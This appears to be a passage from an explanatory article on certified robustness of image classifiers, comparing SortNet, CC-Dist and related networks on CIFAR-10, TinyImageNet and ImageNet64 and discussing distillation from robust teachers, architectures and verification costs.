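SortNet (2022), a different kind of network, has the best certified accuracy in these comparisons at 8/255. It is 1-Lipschitz by construction, which here means that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An attacker with a budget of ε can therefore lower a margin by at most 2ε, so any correctly classified image whose margin exceeds 2ε is certified. Certification takes one forward pass and no relaxation, and the guarantee is as rigorous as one from branch and bound.

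| Data set and ε | SortNet, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% / 9.54% | 28.17% / 13.96% |

SortNet is far behind at the small radii but almost five points ahead at 8/255, with nearly the same clean accuracy. A better verifier couldn't make up that difference, because the true robust accuracy of both the CC-Dist and AD-CERT networks is below SortNet's certified accuracy. AutoAttack reduces them to 36.80% and 36.69%, respectively.

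De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. The adversarially trained teacher is a reason for caution about that explanation, because it is a ReLU network of the same size and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.62%, slightly above SortNet's certified score. If most of that robustness is real, the architecture can be robust enough, and the difficulty is training a version that a verifier can certify. De Palma proposes distilling from robust teachers into Lipschitz networks as a next step, and notes that extra generated training data already improves SortNet.

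Randomised smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over many noisy copies of it. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and the method works best against attacks bounded in Euclidean distance, so its scores are not comparable with these.

### Other networks and larger images

Nearly all these results come from one seven-layer convolutional network, on images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, against attackers who can change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. On ImageNet64, the hardest test so far, CC-Dist roughly doubled the clean and certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues had reached, but it still misclassifies more than 70% of the unaltered images.

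De Palma also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It reached 74.01% clean and 53.63% certified accuracy with a teacher of the same design, compared with 73.40% and 52.88% without one. Adding a teacher also improved a seven-layer network with tanh units in place of ReLUs, by one point clean and two points certified. Distillation therefore helps other architectures too, but both of these networks scored well below the standard one. Part of that shortfall comes from the verifier, because the branch-and-bound software supported neither network, so De Palma had to certify them with CROWN alone.

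Kaulen and colleagues varied the depth and width of the convolutional network at the same radius. A wider seven-layer network gave very strong results, but networks of the standard width made up more than half of SABR's trade-off curve, and a five-layer network was on the curves for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. They limited the verifier to 300 seconds per image in this test, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

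None of these experiments covers text, malware or other data outside vision, and De Palma expects each new domain to bring new difficulties. A certificate for one radius also doesn't protect against other kinds of change. A deployed system can't easily check each input as it arrives, because De Palma estimates that verifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 11 seconds on average per 32 × 32 pixel image.
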